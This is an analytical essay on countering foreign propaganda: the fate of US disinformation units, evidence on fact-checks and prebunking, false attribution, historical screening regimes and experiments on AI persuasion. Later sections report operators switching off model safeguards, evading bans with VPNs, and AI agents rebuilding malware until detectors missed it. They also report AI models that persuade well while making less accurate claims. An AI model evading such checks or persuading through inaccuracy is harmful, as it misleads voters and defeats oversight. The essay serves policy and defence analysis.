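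The Swedish agency also deals only with foreign senders. Soon after it opened, it faced false claims that Swedish social services were kidnapping Muslim children. Foreign accounts spread the story, but some protesters were parents with real grievances about their own cases. Officials could rebut the kidnapping claim without treating those parents as agents of a foreign campaign.

It is hard to say which unit has done best. CGSR's *Disinformation Workshop Summary*, from a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, notes that there are no agreed measures of how well countermeasures work. Storm-1516 is a discouraging case, since Linvill told Jackson and Hendrix in the interview published in December 2026 that the campaign had launched new stories only the previous week. Exposure put at risk the arms agreements and scientific help that Gorbachev wanted, but a government already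 at war and under sanctions has less to lose.

### Why units close

A unit that succeeds can lose its purpose, or appear to. Rumour control ended when the war did, and the working group ended when the Soviet Union dissolved. Sweden abolished an earlier psychological defence board in 2008 and had to start again 14 years later. These units are easy to close because few voters notice them, but a replacement has to find specialists and contacts that the old unit took years to acquire.

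A unit that tracks foreign propaganda at home will soon be examining its own citizens, because a message from abroad usually succeeds when local people repeat it. Even the working group's 1987 report had a chapter on Soviet influence in the United States that covered peace groups and trade unions. The Soviet news agency TASS complained that Washington treated any organisation that opposed it as a Russian front. TASS had an obvious interest in saying so, but many Americans in the peace movement did oppose nuclear weapons for their own reasons.

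The Global Engagement Center closed amid accusations of censorship. It had given $100,000 to the Global Disinformation Index, which separately rated several conservative American news sites as high risks for advertisers. Two conservative outlets and the state of Texas sued in 2023. The center had also sent Twitter a list of about 5,500 accounts that it linked to Chinese disinformation, and Twitter's staff found Western government accounts and CNN employees on the list. The center sometimes named American websites and accounts that it said were amplifying misinformation, according to AP's *The State Department closes the office that flags disinformation*.

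Congress let the center's mandate expire in December 2024. The State Department moved some of its work to a smaller office, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed on 16 April 2025. Rubio accused the office of using public money "to actively silence and censor the voices of Americans" (The Hill, *Rubio ends controversial State Department hub tracking foreign disinformation*). Democrats replied that closing it gave Russia and China more freedom to act (KSL, *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation*). Issue One, a political reform group, noted that both parties had supported the center when it began.

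The critics were right that a foreign policy office shouldn't be involved, even indirectly, in rating American newspapers. It is also serious for a government to list an account wrongly. But the center couldn't order a platform to remove anything, and much of its work, such as exposing a planned Russian campaign in Latin America in 2023, had little to do with American speech. Congress could have barred it from funding ratings of American media and let its other work continue.

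In February 2025 the Justice Department also disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and the cybersecurity agency CISA put staff who worked on election disinformation on leave. In August 2025 the director of national intelligence announced deep cuts to the centre that coordinated intelligence on foreign influence.

### Who did the work in the 2026 midterms

Before the 2024 election, federal agencies sometimes answered propaganda within a day. The FBI and two other agencies publicly blamed Russia for a fake video of someone destroying ballots in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, the day after it appeared.

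Private groups did most of the visible work in 2026. Researchers traced the Talarico video, OpenAI exposed the "false front" operations, and Clemson, DFRLab and NewsGuard followed Russian campaigns. The US government also played a part, as its officials were among the sources for the New York Times report on Iranian and Chinese AI agents.

These groups are hard to accuse of state censorship, but they cannot intercept a foreign government's messages. Each company sees only the activity on its own services. No official body had the job of comparing their evidence and telling voters how serious a case was.

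### What experiments show

Good experimental evidence supports rebuttal. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain in 2020 and found that they lowered belief in false claims by 0.59 points on a five-point scale. Most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. But John Carey and co-authors found that fact-checks about Covid-19 in the United States, Britain and Canada lost their effect within weeks.

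Cameron Martel and David Rand found that warning labels saying fact-checkers had disputed a headline reduced belief in false headlines by about 28% and sharing by 25%. Among people who most distrusted fact-checkers, the reductions were 13% and 17%. These are averages from surveys in which people had reason to read the labels, so the effect on someone scrolling quickly is probably smaller.

Naming the source is less reliable. Nassetta and Gross found that a label on RT's election misinformation helped if people noticed it. But Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter found that reading RT made Americans 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to want their country to give up its role as a cooperative world leader, even when told that the Russian government funds it. This may be because readers can accept an argument about American policy regardless of who makes it, whereas believing a claim about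 an event depends more on trusting whoever reports it.

A unit can also warn people in advance, which researchers call prebunking. In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues showed YouTube users short videos about common tricks, such as emotional language and scapegoating. Within a day, viewers were about 5% better at recognising a trick than people who had not seen the videos. In later experiments, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues found that such texts and videos could still help after about a month, while the effect of an educational game faded sooner. Reminders made the benefits last longer.

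An effect of five per cent could be worthwhile for a video that millions of people see. But people who recognise a trick in a test may still believe a false story about a candidate, and warnings can make people distrust true information as well as false. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed studies of prebunking games and found that players mostly became more suspicious of news in general, without getting better at separating true from false. In an experiment by John Ternovski and colleagues, warnings about deepfakes led people to doubt genuine political videos.

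### When exposure blames the wrong people

False attribution means blaming a message on someone who didn't send it. It harms people who hold an opinion sincerely, because others can dismiss them as foreign agents or bots without answering their arguments.

Commentators used X's disclosure of August 2026 in this way to dismiss Americans who opposed data centres near their homes. The company said that about 200 of the 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, or one in 1,000, had posted about American data centres. Their messages blamed data centres for higher electricity bills and strain on the grid. X itself called this a "legitimate debate", and TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that real data support many of the concerns. It adds that X gave no details of who ran the accounts, how many people they reached or what the other accounts were doing.

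*X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that Darren Linvill then looked for the posts by searching a Clemson archive of suspended accounts for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. The search returned 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 of the accounts had received no engagement. Linvill called the episode a "non-story".

The search may have missed posts without that hashtag. The posts may also have lacked an audience because X had apparently suspended the accounts after two or three posts each. But X's announcement drew 3.2 million views, or about 35,000 for every post Linvill found. Far more people learned of the campaign from the announcement than could have seen the posts, and many of them probably concluded that the campaign had been important.

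Propagandists can gain influence by making people overestimate how much they have, a tactic Facebook called "perception hacking". Just before the 2018 US midterms, a website claiming to speak for Russia's Internet Research Agency boasted of controlling the result, with little evidence that it could. A unit that exposes a network can make this tactic harder by publishing the network's reach as well as its size.

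In October 2026 members of the public wrongly attributed political accounts to Russia. Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex between 7 and 11 October. Posts on X soon claimed that supporters of the German party AfD, Donald Trump and Britain's Reform UK had gone quiet because Russia had been running their accounts. Most of these posts relied on the same chart, which showed automated traffic from Yandex's network. That traffic comes mainly from the program that indexes web pages for Yandex's search engine.

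*Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* (2026), by the social network analysis company Graphika, tested the claims. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 accounts in communities around AfD published 40,365 posts, 4% fewer than the 42,040 posts from 1,037 accounts a week earlier. The Sunday total had recently risen or fallen by as much as 38%. None of the named communities had lost their active accounts or most frequent posters, and the clearest declines were in Russian-speaking groups.

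The results show that the supposed mass disappearance didn't happen. They don't prove that these communities contain no Russian accounts, since an operator in Russia doesn't need Yandex to post on X. Graphika published its check only two days after the third strike, but by then the French newspaper Le Parisien had repeated the claim about AfD, and six of the most popular posts had drawn 6.3 million views.

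## Whether the record applies to bots and AI-written content

Someone who expects platforms to do about as well as past censors and jammers is relying on three premises:

1. Past screening cut the flow of messages where senders couldn't avoid the route. Elsewhere, it mostly displaced them.
2. Checks on content lost ground where disguising a message was cheaper than recognising it.
3. Platforms and AI companies are in much the same position towards bots as those screeners were towards their senders.

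If all three hold, today's screening should reduce deception and shift it elsewhere, but not end it. Controls on routes and accounts should also stay useful longer than checks on content.

The second premise risks being true by definition. If the only evidence that disguise was easy is that the checks failed, then its ease can't explain the failure. Researchers have to measure how hard disguise is separately, as Lowd and Meek did in their spam tests. Those tests suggest that content checks can regain some effectiveness if the screener keeps updating them.

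### Evaders who left no trace

The main objection to the first two premises is that the historical record is biased. A letter that fooled the censors looks like any other letter, and its writer had good reason not to keep notes. Censors also wrote much of their own history, as the US Office of Censorship did when it called its cable censorship "wholly successful". Historians who rely on such records will tend to give the censors too much credit.

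Other gaps have the opposite effect. People who stopped writing because of the censor left no letters, so the record understates deterrence. Writers have probably retold successful evasions more often than failed ones, because a clever evasion makes a good story.

Historians could estimate the missing cases if two independent lists survived, but they rarely have such a pair. Suppose a censor's files list 40 secret letters, the enemy's archives list 50, and 10 letters appear in both. The censor caught 10 of the enemy's 50, or 20%. If the same rate applied to all secret letters, the 40 in the censor's files would be 20% of the total, so the total would be 200. If letters from careless agents were more likely to end up in both lists, the true total would be higher.

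Screeners admitted failure in some records. The KGB's secret test of jamming, the Hungarian Politburo's minutes and the CIA's internal reviews are more believable than a public report, because officials had little reason to invent bad news. Researchers have also checked the jamming evidence against other sources. Parta reports that the estimates from Soviet travellers agreed with interviews of about 25,000 Jewish emigrants, and with unofficial Soviet polls about the dissident Andrei Sakharov and Poland's Solidarity movement. Emigrants may have shared some of the travellers' biases, but the polls were of people who had not left the country.

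The record is therefore good enough to show that when a screener closed one route, senders switched to another, but it is much weaker evidence of how many messages screeners stopped. If many evasions are missing from the record, past screening reduced the flow of messages by less than it seems, which would make it even less likely that screening can end deception today.

### Compulsion, profit and speed

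Critics of the third premise can point out that wartime governments had powers no platform has. Those governments could imprison people for evading the censor, close their borders and expect most citizens to put up with the intrusion. A platform can only close an account, and an operator abroad can then open another.

Platforms lack the powers of wartime mail censors, which is a good reason not to expect them to match wartime mail censorship. But other screeners lacked those powers too. The Soviet Union couldn't give orders to the BBC, Britain could censor mail carried by an American airline at Bermuda only if the planes landed there, and email companies had no authority over spammers. Platforms are more like these screeners, so displacement should be more common today than in wartime mail.

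Public consent is also less dependable now. In August 2026 Sarah Rogers, the US under secretary for public diplomacy, leaked documents from the now-closed Global Engagement Center and said they showed "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election. According to DiResta, the conservative influencer who received the documents called them "nothingburgers". DiResta, who helped run the research partnership that Rogers accused of acting as the proxy, has a stake in the dispute. But the episode shows that a screener's work can become a political issue years later, and researchers who expect this may avoid the subject.

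Another difference is that platforms make money from activity. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Meta, which owns Facebook, had estimated in internal documents that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad. According to the documents, Meta banned advertisers only when its software calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud. That threshold protects both honest advertisers and revenue, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more. Platforms have less reason to tolerate propaganda bots, which probably bring in far less money than scam advertisements and which advertisers don't want to pay to reach.

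Senders can also test changes much faster than a letter-writer could. Suppose a new method works for R days before the screener responds, and the sender then needs C days to find another. The share of time in which the sender operates freely is

R / (R + C)

Speed helps the sender only if the platform can't keep up. If both sides need 60 days, the share is one half. If AI tools let the sender find a new method in one day while the platform needs ten, the share rises to 91%. If the platform also learns to respond in one day, the share returns to one half.

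Hackers have already automated their efforts to avoid detection. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents tested its malware against security products and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. Propagandists usually get less feedback, because when few people see a post, it may be unpopular or the platform may have quietly limited its reach. Platforms also have to check what they find before acting, which is one reason Xiong and colleagues reject the idea of a symmetrical arms race.

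Automation also lets a platform scan every post and compare all its accounts, which no mail censor could do. CIA officers chose a few dozen letters a day by personal taste. Automated screening makes coordination much easier to find, but one bad rule can harm many innocent people at once.

Finally, a propaganda bot needs an audience, so the abolitionist mailing of 1835, jamming and source labels are better guides to the effect of screening than the search for spies' letters, which needed only one reader each.

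### Seven regimes compared

In the table below, an asterisk marks weak evidence, such as a screener's own account, a single test or an estimate based on invented figures.

| Regime | Control of the route | Cost ratio | Speed of adaptation | Harm to innocent senders | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime mail | Strong, but lost for months when aircraft bypassed Bermuda | Unknown | Months on both sides | Censors opened, delayed and cut large numbers of private letters | Displaced some mail; stopped an unknown share of secrets* |
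| CIA mail opening | Strong for Soviet mail through New York | Doesn't apply, since the CIA posted the letters on | Little, because senders didn't know* | 215,820 letters opened | Led the FBI to no illegal agents |
| Propaganda labelling | Weak, because agents had to declare themselves | Unknown | Years for the law, less for senders* | Addressees had to ask for their own mail | Works when people notice the label; senders hide the source |
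| Jamming | Strong near local jammers, weak elsewhere | Above 1 by most estimates* | Minutes to change frequency, years to build transmitters | Everyone nearby lost the station | Less listening, but large audiences remained |
| Spam filters | Strong at the inbox and, for a time, at three banks | Unknown; very cheap for both sides | Days or weeks* | Some real mail goes astray* | Spam became less profitable but continued |
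| Bot detection | Strong at sign-up, weak against bought accounts | From about 1 to over 100, depending on the price of accounts* | Faster for senders* | 13% of genuine accounts in one test; platforms don't publish theirs* | Many takedowns; unknown number missed |
| AI-text detection | Strong only where the AI company adds a watermark | Unknown; rewording and scanning are both cheap | Minutes to reword, longer to retrain* | Flags some non-native writers too often | Poor on single posts, better on whole accounts* |

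The cost column has the least evidence, even though the second premise depends on it. Screeners seldom published their spending, and senders almost never did. The regimes also differ in too many ways for seven rows to show that control of the route caused the better outcomes.

Spam filtering is the closest match to a platform's situation. Private companies screened email, mostly with software, and the senders were often abroad. It is also one of the more encouraging cases, though spammers depended on payments that investigators could block, and most propagandists don't.

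### Russian accounts in the 2016 election

Even a screener that works well may not be worth running if there is little harm to prevent. The most detailed study of people's exposure to a real influence campaign is *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023). Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users repeatedly during the 2016 election campaign and collected the posts that appeared in their timelines.

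About 15 people, 1% of the users, accounted for 70% of exposures to the Russian posts. In the final month, the average timeline contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news organisations. People who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents. Most of them presumably already supported Donald Trump, so the posts could have changed few minds.

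The researchers compared each person's opinions in April with those shortly before the election, and found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in opinions or votes. They estimated that exposure lowered Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 to a gain of 0.78. The interval just includes a gain as large as Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, though Hillary Clinton would have needed several more states to win the election.

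The study can't establish cause because people did not receive the posts at random. It also covered only Twitter and didn't measure the effect of hacked emails or the long public argument about Russian interference. Still, its results make it very unlikely that the posts themselves had a large effect on votes.

In the study, 1% of the Russian accounts produced 89% of the Russian posts that reached people's timelines. Twitter could have prevented most of the exposure by removing those few accounts early. Removing the other 99% would have been a much larger takedown but would have prevented little of the exposure. Timing mattered too, because by election day 75% to 80% of exposures came through reposts, mostly by ordinary users.

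### Experiments on AI persuasion

Chatbots might be more persuasive than those posts, because they can answer each person's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 76,977 British adults who talked with one of 19 language models that argued for a political position. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale, and the most persuasive standard model moved the average by almost 12 points. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than half a point.

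The models were most persuasive when told to give plenty of information, but their claims then became less accurate. The researchers also selected the most persuasive replies from a small open-weight model, which raised its effect from about 6 points to 9. That made it about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. An operator banned by OpenAI may therefore lose little persuasive power by switching to a privately run model.

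Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that chatbots were about as persuasive as videos made by people. Whether the chatbot introduced itself as an AI or as a human made no measurable difference to how persuasive it was. This is a problem for laws that rely on bot labels, because the labels may satisfy people's right to know without making them harder to persuade.

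In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that argued for candidates in the American, Canadian and Polish elections. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects could differ in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

AI's advantage over people in persuasion became clearer in 2026. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), every model tested was more persuasive than the human comparison on immigration. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with skilled opponents, including professional canvassers and four world debating champions. AI was more persuasive even though the opponents could prepare in advance and competed for cash prizes.

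| Experiment | People persuaded or tested | Effect of the AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 | Up to about 12 points out of 100 | No human persuaders |
| Chen and colleagues | 10,417 | 0.36 points on a five-point scale | 0.35 for a video of a teacher |
| Lin and colleagues | 5,954 | 1.5 to 3.9 points in the United States, about 10 in Canada and Poland | Larger than most video adverts |
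| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 6,923 | About 14 points out of 100 | 4.6 points more than elite debaters, 5.9 more than canvassers |

These effects fade. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

The conditions also favoured AI. Its messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and contained many more factual claims. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 50 words at human typing speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Bots' short social media posts are no longer than those messages. The participants were also paid, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

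In real life, reaching people is harder than persuading them. Suppose bots contact a million people and one in 1,000 agrees to a conversation that moves their opinion by 14 points. The average shift across the million is 0.014 points. Replacing the AI with elite debaters, who managed about 8 points, would lower the average to 0.008, while getting three people in 1,000 to talk would triple it. Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for conventional campaigning, but thought conventional methods were much easier to expand.

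Screeners would probably do more good by limiting how many people a bot can contact than by making its arguments slightly worse. Bot detection wouldn't help against a company that controls a popular chatbot, because the company could influence the chatbot's existing users without creating fake accounts.

### What happens outside the laboratory

Tadepalli concludes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that the large effects found in studies have not carried over to the real world. That is a fair summary of the evidence so far, but researchers have lost much of the data they would need to find such effects. A shift of one or two points would be hard to detect even with good data, since opinion polls often have larger errors.

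*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared articles from before and after a working propaganda site with ties to Russia adopted AI. After adopting AI, the site published more and covered a wider range of subjects, while its articles stayed about as persuasive as before. In October 2026 DiResta wrote that AI can increase both the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that questions remain about their influence on public opinion.

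### Changing the subject

Propaganda can also succeed by changing what people talk about, even if it changes no one's opinion. Communication researchers call this agenda-setting. In a study of the 1968 American presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw found that undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, thought the most important issues were the ones the news media covered most. Editors also respond to what readers care about, so this match doesn't prove that the coverage shaped voters' priorities.

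A later experiment, published in 2017, provides evidence of cause. Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish articles on agreed subjects in randomly chosen weeks. They reported that the articles added about 13,000 Twitter posts to the national discussion of a subject over a week, equal to 63% of a normal day's volume.

The Clemson team found that invented stories took up 8% of talk about President Zelenskyy. This doesn't conflict with the results from 2016, because Eady and colleagues measured opinions and votes, while the Clemson team measured conversation. In the interview with Jackson and Hendrix, Linvill argues that a campaign can influence politicians who mistake the online conversation for public opinion. Senator Thom Tillis gave some support for this in December 2023, when he told CNN that the idea of people buying yachts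 with American money had come up in the debate over aid to Ukraine. The story reached lawmakers but didn't stop the aid, since Congress approved a large package the following April.

If a sender mainly wants attention, a platform does better to slow a story before it spreads than to rebut or remove it afterwards, because a rebuttal or removal may add to the conversation.

### Historians and the Cold War comparison

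The historian Calder Walton argues for learning from the Cold War in his 2022 article *What's Old Is New Again*. He compares recent Russian and Chinese disinformation about American race relations and Covid-19 with earlier Soviet campaigns on race and AIDS. The campaigns are strikingly similar, even in their use of real grievances to make false stories believable. This suggests that officials could recognise a new campaign sooner if they knew the old ones.

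Thomas Rid, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, also sees continuity but is more doubtful about what the campaigns achieved. In the 2020 book *Active Measures*, Rid traces a century of such operations and stresses that their effects are hard to measure, even for the people who run them. In 2024, after examining leaked files from a Russian contractor, Rid argued that the contractor had exaggerated its success to its clients and that anxious Western coverage had helped it most. Rid's history is therefore partly a warning against giving every campaign as much publicity as possible.

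Gavin Wilde, a former US National Security Council official, is more sceptical in *From Panic to Policy*, also published in 2024. He argues that Americans have feared foreign propaganda for about a century without good evidence that it has much power over people, and that the fear distracts them from domestic causes of distrust. Parta's study includes an example of such limits, in which Western radio had difficulty winning Soviet sympathy for Solidarity when people felt directly threatened and Soviet media played on their fears.

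Rachel Kuo and Alice Marwick argued in a 2021 article that research centred on foreign interference neglects a longer record of disinformation about race inside the United States, some of it spread by American politicians and media. Historical comparisons can also mislead. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong found that when American leaders decided to fight in Vietnam, they relied on comparisons with Korea and with the appeasement of Hitler at Munich, often chose them for superficial similarities, and kept to them despite contrary evidence.

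These disagreements are narrower than they look, because Walton's comparison is mainly about methods and the sceptics mainly dispute effects. Propagandists have clearly reused many of the old methods, but the historical evidence on their effects is poor. Someone can accept that Storm-1516 launders stories much as the KGB did and still doubt that either changed many minds.

### Three predictions

If the argument from history is right, operators who lose one route should find another. The best recent example is the Chinese campaign against Japan's prime minister, which appears to have gone ahead with other models after ChatGPT refused to plan it. The AI agents that opened fake accounts for Iranian, Chinese and Israeli groups also ran on freely available Chinese models. Frenkel and colleagues report that in most cases the operators had switched off the models' safeguards.

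That is consistent with displacement, but those operators may simply have preferred a free model they could modify. Two groups, both probably Chinese, used VPNs to stay on ChatGPT, which is evidence against a general move to private models. Operators who gave up after a ban would also leave no later campaign to find. The prediction has held in individual cases, but nobody knows what share of banned operators move elsewhere.

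The record also implies that checks on single messages should become less effective, while checks on accounts and routes remain effective. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) argues that AI has removed many of the repetitive patterns that once exposed bot networks, and cites a study in which more than half of AI-written election disinformation was indistinguishable from human journalism. *IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026) likewise argues that nobody can identify an adaptive AI campaign from isolated messages. Schroeder's software simulates such campaigns with up to 100,000 agents and records who saw what. It can help researchers test detectors, though it only simulates changes in belief.

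Behaviour still exposed the French advertising agency's network of about 70 news sites. Anthropic noticed that the sites had published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The sites also shared hosting, and the agency had registered them within ten weeks. AI-text detectors likewise do much better in tests on whole accounts than on single posts.

But AI companies also find operations by reading what users ask for, which is a check on content. This limits the prediction, because although checks on finished posts are becoming less effective, checks on drafts and instructions still work wherever the operator depends on a company's model. The evidence may also overstate how well behavioural checks work, because a network that varied its timing and hosting would be less likely to appear in a report.

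The last prediction is that screening will reduce deception but not end it. Deception has persisted, and Storm-1516 was still launching stories in late 2026. But Anthropic found that most of the propaganda it traced drew little or no genuine engagement.

It is much harder to say whether screening has reduced deception. Low engagement could mean that screening works, or that most propaganda is dull and would have failed anyway. A platform could separate the two explanations by removing a random half of newly found networks at once and the rest a few days later, then comparing how far their stories spread. It would have to leave some known deception online for those few days and explain that to its users.
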